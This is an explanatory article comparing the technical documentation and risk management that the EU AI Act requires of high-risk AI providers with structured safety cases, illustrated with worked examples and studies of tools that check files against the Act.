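# EU AI Act compliance documentation and AI safety cases compared

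## What the AI Act asks providers to write, and what a safety case is

The EU AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It places the most duties on providers of "high-risk" AI systems. A provider is the company or public body that develops a system, or has someone develop it, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. Most of the paperwork comes from two of these duties. Article 9 requires providers to run a risk management system, which is a process of finding, rating and reducing risks throughout the AI system's life. Article 11 and Annex IV require them to draw up technical documentation before the AI system goes on sale.

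Engineers in nuclear power, aviation and several other industries write safety cases. A safety case is a structured argument that uses evidence to show why a system is safe enough for a stated use. Researchers, governments and AI companies have taken up the idea for AI in recent years, which raises a question about what documentation under the AI Act shows. If a provider has a technical file with an entry under every heading of Annex IV, and a risk register (a table of hazards) in which every row has an acceptable rating, has it argued that its system is safe, or only collected the material for such an argument?

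### Which systems, and from when

Some AI systems are high-risk because of the product they belong to. Under Article 6(1), a system is high-risk if it is a safety component of a product covered by one of the EU product laws in Annex I, or is itself such a product, and that law requires a third party to assess the product before it reaches the market. The annex covers products such as toys, lifts, pressure equipment, radio equipment and medical devices. This category became narrower in July 2026. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, shows the changes line by line. A component that serves only convenience, user assistance or performance optimisation no longer counts as a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. Machinery is also no longer on the main list. AI in machines now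 falls under the Machinery Regulation, and the Commission has to add matching AI requirements to that regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028.

Other systems are high-risk because of what people use them for. Annex III lists uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services and benefits, law enforcement, migration and border control, and the courts and elections. A tool that filters job applications is on the list, as is one that scores creditworthiness or helps to decide who gets promoted. The list has an exit. A provider may conclude that its system poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs a narrow procedural task, and then the high-risk requirements fall away. The provider must still write that assessment down and register the system, and the exit does not exist for a system that profiles people. (Providers of general-purpose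 models, the kind behind chatbots, have duties of their own, which for the riskiest models include a Model Report to the AI Office if the provider has signed the EU Code of Practice.)

None of the high-risk requirements applies yet. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026 for Annex III uses and a year later for AI in regulated products. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* in the Official Journal of the European Union (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively. According to the recitals, the technical standards were late, and so was the work of setting up the national authorities that would supervise the rules.

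A high-risk system already on the market before the requirements start to apply to it is exempt until its design changes significantly. If one unit was sold before that date, later units of the same type and model are also exempt until then. Systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed. Many high-risk systems in use at the end of the decade may therefore have no Annex IV file, so the comparison with safety cases mostly concerns new or redesigned systems.

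### The steps of Article 9

The Act defines risk as the combination of how probable a harm is and how severe. Article 9 then sets out what the provider must do about it. The July amendments left the article as it was, and the European Commission's *Article 9* page, which carries the consolidated text of 27 July 2026, describes a "continuous iterative process" with four steps:

- (a) The provider identifies and analyses the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety or fundamental rights when people use the system for its intended purpose.
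- (b) It estimates and evaluates the risks that may emerge in intended use and also under reasonably foreseeable misuse, meaning uses the provider did not intend but could have expected from ordinary human behaviour or from contact with other systems.
- (c) It evaluates further risks that come to light in the data from post-market monitoring, the provider's own follow-up of the system once customers have it.
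- (d) It adopts "appropriate and targeted" measures against the risks from step (a).

The last step oddly refers only to step (a), so on a literal reading the provider must evaluate risks from misuse and risks that emerge later, but need not act on them. Paragraph 5 of the same article is broader, since it requires the provider to eliminate or reduce the risks identified and evaluated under all of paragraph 2. It is probably the safer guide to what the legislature wanted.

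Paragraph 3, however, limits Article 9 to risks that the provider can reasonably mitigate or eliminate through the development or design of the system, or through adequate technical information. Even a serious risk is excluded if the provider cannot address it in these ways.

Paragraph 5 sets an order for dealing with these risks that is familiar from product engineering. The provider must first design out each risk as far as is technically feasible, then add mitigation and control measures for what it cannot eliminate, and give the deployer (the organisation that uses the system) information and, where appropriate, training. The residual risk that remains must be "judged to be acceptable", both for each hazard and for the system overall, but the Act does not define "acceptable".

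The provider tests the system to find the right measures and to make sure that the system performs consistently and meets the requirements. The provider may test at any point in development but must do so before the system goes on the market, against metrics and probabilistic thresholds it has set in advance. It must also consider whether the system is likely to harm people under 18 or other vulnerable groups. A company that already runs a risk process under another EU law, such as a medical device maker, may include all of this in that process.

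### The nine points of Annex IV

Under Article 11, the provider must draw up technical documentation to "demonstrate" that the system complies with the requirements for high-risk systems, and to let national authorities and notified bodies assess whether it does. A notified body is an independent organisation that a member state has designated to carry out conformity assessments, the procedures that show whether a system meets the requirements. In the simpler of the Act's procedures, the provider examines its own documentation without any outsider taking part.

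The European Commission's *Annex IV* page lists the minimum contents, as far as they apply to the system in question:

1. A general description: intended purpose, provider and version, interaction with other hardware and software, the forms in which the system is sold, user interface, instructions for use.
2. The elements of the system and how the provider developed them: methods and third-party components, design choices with their rationale and assumptions, architecture, training data, human oversight, planned changes, test procedures with signed and dated reports, cybersecurity.
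3. Monitoring, functioning and control: capabilities and limits, accuracy overall and for specific groups of people, foreseeable unintended outcomes and sources of risk, oversight measures, input data.
4. The appropriateness of the performance metrics for this system.
5. A detailed description of the Article 9 risk management system.
6. Relevant changes over the system's lifecycle.
7. The harmonised standards applied (European standards that give those who follow them a presumption of conformity) or, where there are none, the solutions the provider adopted instead.
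8. A copy of the EU declaration of conformity.
9. The system for evaluating performance after sale, with the post-market monitoring plan.

The Omnibus did not change the nine points of Annex IV, which are the same as before in Osborne Clarke's copy of the amended Act. The amending text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) changes Annexes I and VIII and adds an Annex XIV. The Omnibus did change how smaller firms may provide the Annex IV elements. The amended text on the European Commission's *Article 11* page lets small and medium-sized enterprises provide them in a simplified manner, on a form that the Commission must draw up and notified bodies must accept. It extends this option to "small mid-caps", companies that have just outgrown the definition of a medium-sized one.

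Most of the nine points require descriptions, lists or copies, but a few also require reasons. Under point 2, the provider must explain why it made its key design choices and what trade-offs it made to meet the requirements. Point 4 requires it to explain why the chosen metrics suit the system. Point 5 is a single line requiring a detailed description of the Article 9 risk management system. It does not specify how much of the reasoning behind each decision the description must contain.

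### What a risk register looks like

Article 9 prescribes no format for that work. In practice many organisations keep a risk register, a spreadsheet with one row per risk. AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency, gives a worked example in its non-binding guide to Article 9, *Guía de gestión de riesgos* (2025). The example system analyses employees' profiles and performance and helps an employer decide whom to promote, which puts it in the employment area of Annex III.

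The provider begins by fixing its risk appetite, the level of risk it is prepared to accept. AESIA would set this very low for a system that administers insulin and much higher for one that recommends films. The guide rates likelihood from 1 to 3 and impact from 1 to 5, and multiplies the two, so that the worst possible rating is 15. For the promotion system it sets the appetite at 4. The provider then goes through the components of the system, asks what could threaten each of them, and writes down the risk that follows. One of the resulting rows looks like this:

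| Component | Threat | Risk | Likelihood | Impact | Rating | Measure | Residual risk | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owner of the data | Deliberate or accidental leak by the owner | Disclosure of employees' personal data | 3 | 4 | 12 | Role-based access control | 4 | Accept |

The likelihood is 3 because the database with the training data initially has no access control and no protection against outside attackers. The impact is 4 because a leak would violate the employees' right to the protection of their personal data. The resulting rating of 12 is far above the appetite, so the provider has to respond. The guide offers four options: mitigate the risk, accept it, avoid it by giving up the activity, or transfer it, for example through insurance. AESIA notes that transfer suits risks to the organisation, while Article 9 is about risks to people. Here the provider mitigates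 the risk by introducing role-based access control, which ties each person's rights over the data to their job. The guide assumes that this lowers the rating to 4, which is within the appetite, and the provider accepts the remaining risk.

Access control does not change how bad a leak would be, so the impact presumably stays at 4, and the likelihood must then have dropped from 3, "very likely", to 1, "unlikely". AESIA gives no derivation for that drop. It calls the rating a qualitative and subjective exercise, in which the provider should aim for consistency across rows rather than numerical precision. The row records the resulting judgement but has no place for the reasons why access control makes a leak unlikely rather than just somewhat less likely, or why a final rating of 4 is low enough for data of this kind. A careful provider may well write those reasons elsewhere in the file. AESIA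 also warns that a risk the organisation fails to identify stays outside the risk management system, and a table of identified risks does not show how many others there are.

### What a safety case is

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) takes its definition of a safety case from the UK Ministry of Defence: a structured argument, backed by evidence, for the claim that a system is safe enough in the particular setting where people will operate it. Typically, the developer writes the case before a major decision, such as whether to release a system. Someone else reviews it, and a board of directors or a regulator then uses it to decide.

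Buhl and colleagues divide a safety case into scope, objectives, arguments and evidence, and illustrate each part with a sketch for a large language model.

The scope states the conditions under which the argument holds. In the sketch, anyone with a free account can use the model, an AI assistant watches for violations of the usage policy, and the developer must write a new case once the model improves by more than a set margin. The objectives are the safety requirements that the case must show the developer has met. In the sketch, it is unacceptable for the model to have a probability of one in ten million or more per year of causing an event with at least 1,000 deaths. The arguments are a hierarchy of claims which, if all true, imply that the system meets the objectives. The argument in the sketch is that the model is not capable enough to cause such an event even if it tried, and this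 is broken down into capabilities that the developer must show the model lacks. The evidence supports the claims at the bottom of the hierarchy, and could be a report by outside testers who attacked the model, or evaluation results with the script that produced them. Buhl and colleagues do not suggest that such a case would be good enough for a real system.

A safety case differs from most compliance documents in its objective. Buhl and colleagues require the objective to concern an outcome, namely that the system is safe enough. Statements about the product, such as "the design follows the standard", or about the process, such as "we tested with the best available techniques", can be steps in the argument but not its conclusion. A collection of relevant information or a checklist of good practice does not qualify as a safety case.

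The conclusion of a safety case is called the top-level claim. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), which draws on the US Defense Department's ethical principles for AI, gives a general version, which is that the system will do what it is meant to do "without introducing unacceptable risks" throughout its life, as long as it stays within its set scope. Nobody can test this claim directly, so whoever writes the case has to break it into smaller claims until a test result or a document can settle each one.

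A common way to lay this out is claims, arguments, evidence, or CAE. In the definitions that Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, use, a claim is a true-or-false statement about a property of some object, an argument is the rule that connects the claim to what we already know or assume, and evidence is an artefact that establishes facts we can trust. For the promotion system from the Spanish guide, a small piece of a safety case might run as follows (the details are invented):

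- Claim: nobody outside the personnel department can read the employee records in the training data.
- Argument: there are only two ways to reach the records, and both pass through an access control that turns away anyone without the right role.
- Evidence: a map of all connections to the database, and the report of a test team that tried both ways and failed to get in.

The register row has a column for the access control, and the test report would go under point 2 of Annex IV. The middle line is new, and a sceptical reader can challenge it. A forgotten backup copy, for example, would be a third way in, and the claim would then fail even though both tests had gone well. Goal Structuring Notation shows the same structure in a diagram, where arrows connect boxes for goals (the claims), strategies (the reasoning) and solutions (the evidence), with further boxes for context and assumptions.

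Such arguments are harder to write for AI than for an aircraft control system. In classical engineering, according to Lee and colleagues, a design follows a precise specification, engineers can list the hazards systematically, and the argument largely stands until the next design change. Developers of modern AI models discover many capabilities only after training. There is often no fixed right answer to test against, so the argument is instead that the system is no worse than the people or software it replaces. A product may also rest on another company's model, which that company can change without notice, a problem many providers of high-risk systems will recognise. Annex IV requires them to document third-party components, but a description written before launch can become outdated when a supplier changes its model. A safety case would need the same regular revision that Article 9 requires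 for the risk management system.

Safety cases began in the British nuclear industry in 1965 and later spread to offshore oil and gas, the railways and defence. Buhl and colleagues connect their rise with a series of accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s. Until then, assurance in energy, petrochemicals and transport had mostly meant following design rules, which critics said gave developers little reason to examine the safety of their systems as a whole. The AI Act instead builds on EU product law, under which a manufacturer declares that a product conforms to the legal requirements and keeps a file to support the declaration.

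People who know both traditions disagree about how much they differ. Some hold that the technical documentation already makes the case for safety, because it must demonstrate compliance, and compliance includes an acceptable residual risk. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) leans this way when it treats the Annex IV file as proof of compliance, detailed enough for others to check. Others reply that the file contains evidence and conclusions but providers don't have to connect them with a structured argument. Still others doubt that a safety case would help much, since critics such as the safety engineer Nancy Leveson have long warned that an adequate one is very hard to write or review, and that a poor one gives false assurance.

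## The view that the technical documentation already makes the case

The view that the technical documentation already makes the case for safety rests largely on Article 11's requirement that the provider "demonstrate" compliance. A list of facts about a system does not demonstrate compliance by itself, so a provider could fill in all nine points of Annex IV and still not meet Article 11 if the documentation left open whether the system complies.

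Two other passages of the article, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces, support this reading. Annex IV sets only the minimum contents of the file, so the provider must add whatever else is needed to demonstrate compliance. The Commission may also amend the annex as technology changes so that the file contains "all the information necessary to assess the compliance of the system". An outsider should therefore be able to judge from the file whether the system complies.

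Annex IV's requirement that providers give reasons for their design choices and metrics also supports this view. Under point 2(b), those reasons include the provider's assumptions about the people on whom the system will be used. Point 4, on the metrics, was added later. *Simplifying software compliance* (Sovrano, Hine and colleagues, 2025) uses an earlier text of the Act, in which the annex had eight points and did not include this one. Article 9(8) requires the provider to set its thresholds before testing, so it cannot choose them to fit the results.

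### The chain of reasoning

Together, these provisions imply a chain from the law to the provider's signature. One example is the accuracy requirement for a tool that estimates how likely a loan applicant is to default. The standard's clause and all the figures in this example are invented.

1. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, which under Article 8 depends on what the system is for.
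2. A clause in a standard turns "appropriate" into something a provider can measure. Suppose it requires a check of calibration, meaning that predicted probabilities match what happens. Of the applicants to whom the tool gives a 10 percent risk, about 10 percent should default.
3. The provider decides, before testing, that predicted and actual default rates may differ by at most 3 percentage points in each of ten score bands, at 95 percent confidence. It then runs the tool on 20,000 past loans that it kept out of the training data, 2,000 for each band.
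4. In the band that comes closest to the limit, the tool predicted 10 percent and 11.4 percent defaulted. With 2,000 loans, the margin of error is about 1.4 points, so the gap could be as large as 2.8 points, just inside the limit. The person responsible signs the test report.
5. The provider does the same for the other requirements, signs the EU declaration of conformity and puts a copy in the file.

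This already looks a lot like claims, arguments and evidence. The legal requirement is the claim, the test report is the evidence, and the clause of the standard serves as the argument, because it gives the rule for when such a test result counts as compliance. A standards committee writes that rule once for all providers, whereas in a safety case each developer writes its own. The advantages of a shared rule are that a reviewer who knows it can apply it to hundreds of files and that a provider cannot easily bend it to suit its product.

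However, the chain is only as sound as that rule. A tool that gave every applicant the average default rate would be perfectly calibrated but useless for telling reliable borrowers from unreliable ones. Somebody therefore has to explain why calibration, probably together with another metric, captures the accuracy that matters for lending, and point 4 makes this the provider's job. Article 9(8) requires the threshold to be appropriate to the intended purpose, but no point of Annex IV expressly requires the provider to explain why it chose 3 points rather than 1 or 5.

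### Harmonised standards and their current state

Harmonised standards are supposed to supply the rules in the middle of the chain. Following a standard gives a presumption of conformity only with the requirements in Articles 9 to 15 that the standard covers, according to the European Commission's request for the standards. The presumption begins only once the Official Journal has published a reference to the standard, and the Commission reviews each standard before publication, as it explained to the European Ombudsman.

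In May 2023 the Commission asked two European standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, to develop these standards. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, records that they missed the original April 2025 deadline and then the extended August 2025 one. By October 2026 there was one harmonised standard, on quality management, and the rest were still in development.

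CEN and CENELEC adopted that standard, EN 18286, in July 2026. Its reference appeared in the Official Journal on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026). The standard mainly helps providers comply with Article 17, as CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) explains. Article 17 requires a company to have consistent procedures for design, testing, data and monitoring. The technical documentation must demonstrate compliance with a different set of requirements, in the section of the Act that ends with Article 15. The standard therefore helps a provider show that it works in an orderly way, but not that a particular credit tool is accurate enough.

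No harmonised standard yet contains the clause in step 2 of the example, and the provider has to describe its own solution under point 7 of Annex IV. A good description would have to explain why that solution is adequate, so the delay leads providers to write some of the argument themselves.

prEN 18228, on risk management, is the standard that bears most directly on safety. The committee finished a draft in December 2025 and sent it to the Commission, according to the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC)'s *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026). National standards bodies then put it out for comment. The German enquiry ran until 11 November 2026, according to DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026), so the text can still change.

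CEN-CENELEC's May 2026 draft, *AI Risk Management* (2026), requires providers to set objective criteria for which risks are acceptable but "does not specify acceptable risk levels". Providers use separate processes to set the criteria for individual risks and for the overall residual risk, then evaluate the overall residual risk under a separate clause, clause 10. According to the introduction, providers are expected to consider the state of the art when they determine whether the system is suitable for the market. The draft therefore requires an overall judgement on a question close to the top-level claim of a safety case.

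It is less clear whether this has to be a reasoned judgement. The draft defines the risk management file as a "set of records and other documents" that risk management produces, and verification as confirming with objective evidence that a system fulfils specified requirements. These definitions fit the chain well, but neither mentions an argument leading from the records to the overall judgement. The draft also has an annex on objective evidence for the acceptability criteria, which suggests the committee at least wants providers to be able to defend the criteria.

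### Mapping the requirements to checks

Others have tried to fill in the middle of the chain without waiting for the standards. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act*, by researchers at institutes in Luxembourg and Sweden, breaks the Act down into 11 requirements, 48 sub-requirements and 66 verification activities. Seven of the requirements, including human oversight, robustness and transparency, follow the EU expert group's 2019 guidelines on trustworthy AI. The other four are quality management, risk management, technical documentation and record-keeping. Each activity has a source, such as an ISO standard or an auditors' manual, and a target, which can be the data, the model, the company's processes or the final product.

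The researchers distinguish tests, which measure how a system behaves, from controls, which are checks on procedures, documents and safeguards. They label 13 of the 66 activities as tests and 53 as controls. A typical control is to confirm that a chart shows who is responsible for each task, or that the company tracks document versions. A provider could therefore complete most of the list without learning much about how its system performs. The count is a weak guide to importance, though, and one serious attempt to break a system may matter more than ten checks of this kind.

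The mapping has a single activity for accuracy, a test of whether the model's confidence scores match its performance. This is the calibration check from the example, and it has the same limitation. Two activities under technical documentation extend the chain. The provider compiles its validation results so that a reader can trace them to requirements, risks and the intended purpose, and it draws up an overview that links each obligation to its evidence. Such an overview would help any reviewer find the report for each obligation, but not learn why that report is sufficient.

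The researchers apply the mapping to a system for detecting cyberattacks on a vehicle's internal network, which is being tested at the Swedish vehicle maker Scania. They note under accuracy that the metrics include confidence intervals and that engineers can adjust the detection rules' thresholds. They list the detection rate, the delay in heavy traffic, robustness to noise and calibration curves under validation evidence. They give no results or pass marks, and they word several entries as instructions for work still to do. This example is good evidence that the mapping can organise the material for a real system, but it provides no evidence that the material would persuade a sceptic, and the researchers do not claim that it would. They describe the mapping as neither prescriptive nor exhaustive.

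Sometimes the provider cannot get the evidence at all. In *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) worked with the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo to turn Articles 9 to 15 and Annex IV into guiding questions for recruitment systems that use another company's language model. The provider of the recruitment system has to demonstrate compliance, but the model's developer may keep the necessary technical information secret. A better standard would not by itself give the provider access to that information.

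### Can readers check a file against the Act?

If a file demonstrates compliance, competent readers should be able to check it and mostly reach the same verdict. Two studies have tested parts of this claim.

Siqueira de Cerqueira, Kemell and colleagues (2026), in *Tailoring EU AI Act Requirements from a System's Documentation*, tested the first step, working out what the law requires of a particular system. Their tool, TERE4AI, reads a system's documentation, extracts facts from it, determines the risk level and uses a language model to write requirements that cite the Act. In November 2026 they ran it on two open-source systems, one that ranks résumés and one that marks organs and other structures in medical scans. It produced 250 requirements. Five AI ethics experts, none of them a lawyer, rated a random sample of 37 from Articles 9 to 15.

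A majority of the experts rated all 37 requirements as correct and complete with respect to the passages they cited, 35 as clear and 36 as specific to the system. Since at least 95 percent of the scores on each criterion were high, the ratings do not separate the better requirements from the weaker ones. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement on which zero means no better than chance, was slightly negative for correctness and completeness. The researchers also had a second language model rate the sample, and it matched the experts' majority no more often than rating everything high would have.

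The results are encouraging for anyone who wants to turn the Act into a list of tasks for a specific product, but the experts' comments are more of a problem for the chain. Some experts noted that subjectively worded requirements leave open how much the provider has to do and how anyone would verify that it has done it, which the missing standards should settle. The documentation was also thin. The tool found six of the 44 facts it looks for in one system's documentation and five in the other's, although some of the 44 are signs of prohibited practices that there is no reason to mention in ordinary documentation. Neither repository contained a file written for Annex IV, and the study did not test whether either system complies.

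Sovrano and colleagues turned Annex IV and the articles it refers to into 65 yes-or-no questions, such as whether the documentation states the system's intended purpose. They then drafted documentation for two prototypes, a credit approval system and one that predicts medical spending, based on IBM tutorials. The drafts lacked about half of the required information.

The researchers first tested whether software could find the gaps. They compared two versions of ChatGPT, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, with DoXpert, a tool that retrieves the relevant paragraphs and has ChatGPT answer from those alone. DoXpert answered 82 percent of the questions correctly for the medical system and 83 percent for the credit system. The published rates imply that it caught 48 of the 67 gaps. GPT-4 answered about 70 percent of the questions correctly. GPT-3.5 got about half right and judged almost everything compliant.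 For example, it counted the credit system's machine-learning algorithm as part of a risk management system that the draft did not describe.

The researchers then used DoXpert's feedback to extend the drafts to about twice their length, and three legal experts went through the same 65 questions. The second test was how well the tools matched the experts' majority:

| | Credit approval | Medical spending |
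|---|---|---|
| Questions the majority answered "yes" | 61 of 65 | 53 of 65 |
| DoXpert agrees with the majority | 96.9% | 84.6% |
| Always answering "yes" | 93.9% | 81.5% |
| GPT-4 agrees with the majority | 53.8% | 47.7% |
| Questions on which the three experts were not unanimous | 14 of 65 | 21 of 65 |

DoXpert scores well here, but for each system it gets only two more questions right than a tool that always answers "yes". The majority still found 16 gaps across the two files, and the rates imply that DoXpert caught five of them. This low count is partly a result of the study's design, since the researchers had already filled the gaps that DoXpert could detect. The language models also date from June 2023 and are far behind current ones, so the scores are little evidence of what such tools could do now.

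The experts' disagreement does not depend on the software. Most of the questions were only about whether a piece of information was present, yet the three experts split on about a fifth of them for one system and a third for the other. More training might reduce the disagreement, since the experts had different levels of experience and the two who had worked together before agreed most often. Sovrano and colleagues found that the experts tended to agree more where the documentation gave fuller explanations. In roughly two out of three comparisons, a question on which they all agreed scored higher on an automatic measure of explanatory depth and relevance than one on which they split. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that written reasons help even with a checklist.

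The study also shows a limit of checking documents. DoXpert reported that the draft for the credit system, a prototype, lacked an assessment of human oversight. The researchers added paragraphs describing several layers of oversight, and this new text was enough to change the answer to "yes". A real provider would have to back such paragraphs with test reports and records, and a reviewer would have to look at those as well.

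### Does conformity amount to safety?

Even if all the standards exist, the evidence is available and every reviewer agrees, one can still object that the chain only proves conformity with a list of requirements, and that a system can meet them all and be dangerous for a reason not on the list. The Act allows for this in Article 82, which covers AI systems that comply with the Act but still present a risk.

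The reply is that the legislature chose the requirements to protect people from risk. According to the recitals of the 2026 amendment in the Official Journal of the European Union, the Act's provisions are meant to achieve a "level of protection for health, safety and fundamental rights from AI-related risks". Punzi and colleagues likewise read the requirements for high-risk systems as meant to ensure adequate product safety. Meeting the requirements would reduce risk, since a more accurate credit tool wrongly turns away fewer people, logs help the provider notice errors, and human oversight gives somebody the chance to correct them. Article 9 also requires the provider to judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. On this view, the legislature has already argued that systems which meet the requirements are safe enough, and each provider only has to show that its system meets them.

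The strength of this reply depends on how well the drafters anticipated what can go wrong. Building codes deserve trust largely because they draw on lessons from earlier fires and collapses. For credit scoring or recruitment, where researchers have studied errors and discrimination for years, the Act's requirements probably cover much of the danger. For a new kind of system, conformity is weaker evidence of safety, and there will be no track record to support the inference until the requirements apply.

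## The view that a structured argument is missing

The AI Act does not set out an argument that systems which meet its requirements are safe enough, though the legislature may have had one. Wolny, Vock and colleagues (2025), in *The need for systematic approaches in risk assessment of safety-critical AI-applications*, looked for such an argument in the Act and the Machinery Regulation. They found "no structured argument that explains why the achievement of regulatory requirements implies safety", and nothing in the recitals to show that the list of requirements is complete. Three of the four authors work for German public authorities.

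The fourth, Rasmus Adler of a Fraunhofer institute for software engineering, had earlier made the same point about technical standards. Adler and Klaes (2022) argue in *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* that an auditor can check every document a safety standard demands, but the reason those documents demonstrate safety remains implicit. This does little harm as long as the assumptions behind the standard hold. One of them is that safety functions are simple, like a light barrier that stops a machine when something breaks the beam. That assumption doesn't hold for a mobile robot that has to recognise a cyclist in a work yard and steer around them. The robot's maker could follow every clause of the standard and still leave a gap in the safety argument, which would be hard to find if nobody had written the argument down.

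Adler and Klaes also note that functional safety standards set a target of at most one failure in 10,000 demands for the strictest level of safety function. In 2022, machine-learning models for common classification tasks got between 1 in 10 and 1 in 1,000 cases wrong, even after developers had taken many of the usual measures. A standards committee therefore cannot simply add a column for AI to the existing tables of measures, so the maker has to argue, for its own product, that the rest of the system makes up for the model's errors.

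### Outcomes, processes and products

According to Buhl and colleagues, the conclusion of a safety case must be a claim about an outcome, rather than about a process or a product. Suppose a robot arm shares a work area with people and stops when a camera with a machine-learning model detects someone. Its maker might prove that its engineers tested the detector with the best available methods, which is a claim about a process, or that the camera and the stop circuit follow the relevant standards, which is a claim about the product. Or it might prove that the arm will seriously injure at most one person in 1,000 years of operation, which is a claim about an outcome.

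They apply the same test to AI companies' safety frameworks, which set out how a company will manage the risks of its models. A developer may be able to show that a model stays below every capability threshold in its framework, but in a safety case it must also explain why models below those thresholds are safe enough. By analogy, a provider that has fully complied with Article 9 would have to explain why this has reduced the risk enough.

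It is easy to slip from a claim about how a system was developed to a claim about the system itself. *Annexe 5*, guidance from the UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, gives an example in which the claim is that a system is sufficiently robust. The supporting argument is that the developer trained it on adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a model fail. This argument describes a process and supports the claim only if the training worked. Showing that it worked requires testing the finished system.

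The Act addresses outcomes as well as process, since Article 9 calls for a judgement on overall residual risk. However, the Act does not clearly require providers to set out the reasoning behind this judgement in a form that others can check.

### The parts of an argument

The robot arm can also show what such reasoning consists of. All the figures in the example are invented.

The top-level claim is that the arm, when used in the marked area of one particular factory, seriously injures at most one person per 1,000 years of operation. Nobody can watch the arm for 1,000 years, so the maker breaks the claim down into sub-claims that it can check:

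1. People enter the area at most 1,000 times a year.
2. The detector misses at most 1 in 1,000 of them.
3. The arm is moving within reach of the entrance at most 1 percent of the time.
4. If the detector misses someone while the arm is within reach, the person suffers a serious injury in at most 1 case in 10, because the arm moves slowly.

The next part, the justification, is the reason these sub-claims together are enough. In this case, 1,000 × 1/1,000 × 1/100 × 1/10 = 1/1,000 serious injuries a year, which is exactly the limit. The multiplication is valid only if the detector is no more likely to miss people when the arm is near the entrance than at other times.

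Lee and colleagues sort the arguments in AI safety cases into demonstrative, comparative, causal, risk-based and normative ones, and expect real cases to mix them. The robot's argument is risk-based, but the maker of a tool that ranks job applicants might prefer a comparative argument that the tool makes no more errors than the recruiters it assists.

Context and assumptions set the limits within which the argument holds. The context here includes the factory, the camera model and the people who work there. The ICO defines assumptions as claims that the author takes as true without further backing. Adler and Klaes give the example of an infrared camera, which can detect workers only if their body heat is visible through their clothes. For this assumption to hold, the customer may have to restrict what people wear in the area.

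The evidence for the first sub-claim could be a year of records from the door. For the second, the maker could send people into the area 3,000 times. A detector that misses 1 in 1,000 entries would have only about a 5 percent chance of catching all 3,000, so a test with no misses supports the sub-claim with 95 percent confidence, as long as the test entries resemble real ones.

A defeater is a reason why a claim might be false or why the evidence might fail to support it. If all the test entries took place in summer, they provide little evidence about workers in thick winter jackets. Another defeater concerns the justification. Suppose the arm blocks the camera's view whenever it stretches towards the entrance, and all the misses happen then. All four sub-claims can still be true, but the factor of 1/100 no longer applies, because the arm is always within reach when the detector fails. The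 result is one serious injury in ten years, a hundred times the limit. A file with a good report on each of the four sub-claims would not reveal the problem. The maker could add a second camera, and the safety case would record both the objection and the response.

The last part is an assessment of confidence. Buhl and colleagues expect developers to state how sure they are of each claim and of the conclusion. A developer that is 95 percent sure of each of four sub-claims may be only about 80 percent sure that all of them hold, and that figure assumes the sub-claims are independent. Researchers have proposed formulas for calculating confidence in a whole argument, but Adler and Klaes cite a review that found "no plausible justification" for relying on any of them when deciding which critical systems to deploy. Somebody therefore has to judge whether the search for defeaters was thorough and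 the responses were good.

Vague claims make this judgement harder. Wolny and colleagues describe arguments in which "the system is sufficiently safe" breaks down, over many steps, into "the training data are sufficiently good" and "the model is sufficiently correct". How good the data have to be depends on how correct the model must be, so a reviewer cannot settle one claim without the other. Adler and Klaes suggest a different split for a machine-learning component. The maker first has to show that conventional software could not do the job and that the rest of the system limits the damage when the model fails. It then argues that it has reduced the probability of dangerous failures as far as reasonably practicable, and separately that the remaining probability meets a set target.

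### What Annex IV supplies

A good technical file would contain much of this material. The table covers the nine points of Annex IV and ends with the parts of a safety case that none of them requires.

| Annex IV point | Part of a safety case it can fill | What the provider could still leave out |
|---|---|---|
| 1. General description | Scope and context, such as intended purpose, version and connected systems | The conditions under which the safety claim no longer holds |
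| 2. Elements and development | Evidence from tests, reasons for design choices, some assumptions | Why the tests are enough |
| 3. Monitoring, functioning and control | Context (the system's limits) and possible defeaters (foreseeable unintended outcomes and sources of risk) | A response to each defeater |
| 4. Performance metrics | Justification for the step from a measurement to a claim about performance | The step from performance to safety |
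| 5. Risk management system | Sub-claims about single hazards, and a top-level claim if the description includes the judgement on overall residual risk | The reasons for that judgement |
| 6. Changes over the lifecycle | Updates to scope and context | Which claims each change affects |
| 7. Standards or other solutions | Ready-made reasoning for the requirements that a standard covers | Why meeting them makes this system safe enough |
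| 8. Declaration of conformity | A top-level claim about conformity | A claim about risk |
| 9. Post-market monitoring | Evidence from use | Which claims the data would confirm or refute |
| None | Justification that all the sub-claims together suffice, a systematic search for defeaters, a stated level of confidence | All of these |

Points 2 and 4 require reasons for individual choices, whereas the entries in the last row concern the argument as a whole, which is where the robot's maker went wrong.

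Nothing in the Act prevents a provider from adding these parts, and some compliance tools already encourage something similar. Annex IV requires a description of how the system interacts with other hardware and software. In their checklist, Punzi and colleagues also ask whether these interactions could affect compliance and how the provider would deal with that, which amounts to looking for a defeater. They also ask whether the provider has assessed how comprehensive its documentation is. This question is useful, but the robot's file could be comprehensive and still leave out the blocked camera.

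A standard could require the missing parts, as has happened in the car industry, without any change to the Act. Wolny and colleagues report that the safety case is a core concept in ISO/PAS 8800, which covers AI in road vehicles, while the main machinery standards do not address safety cases.

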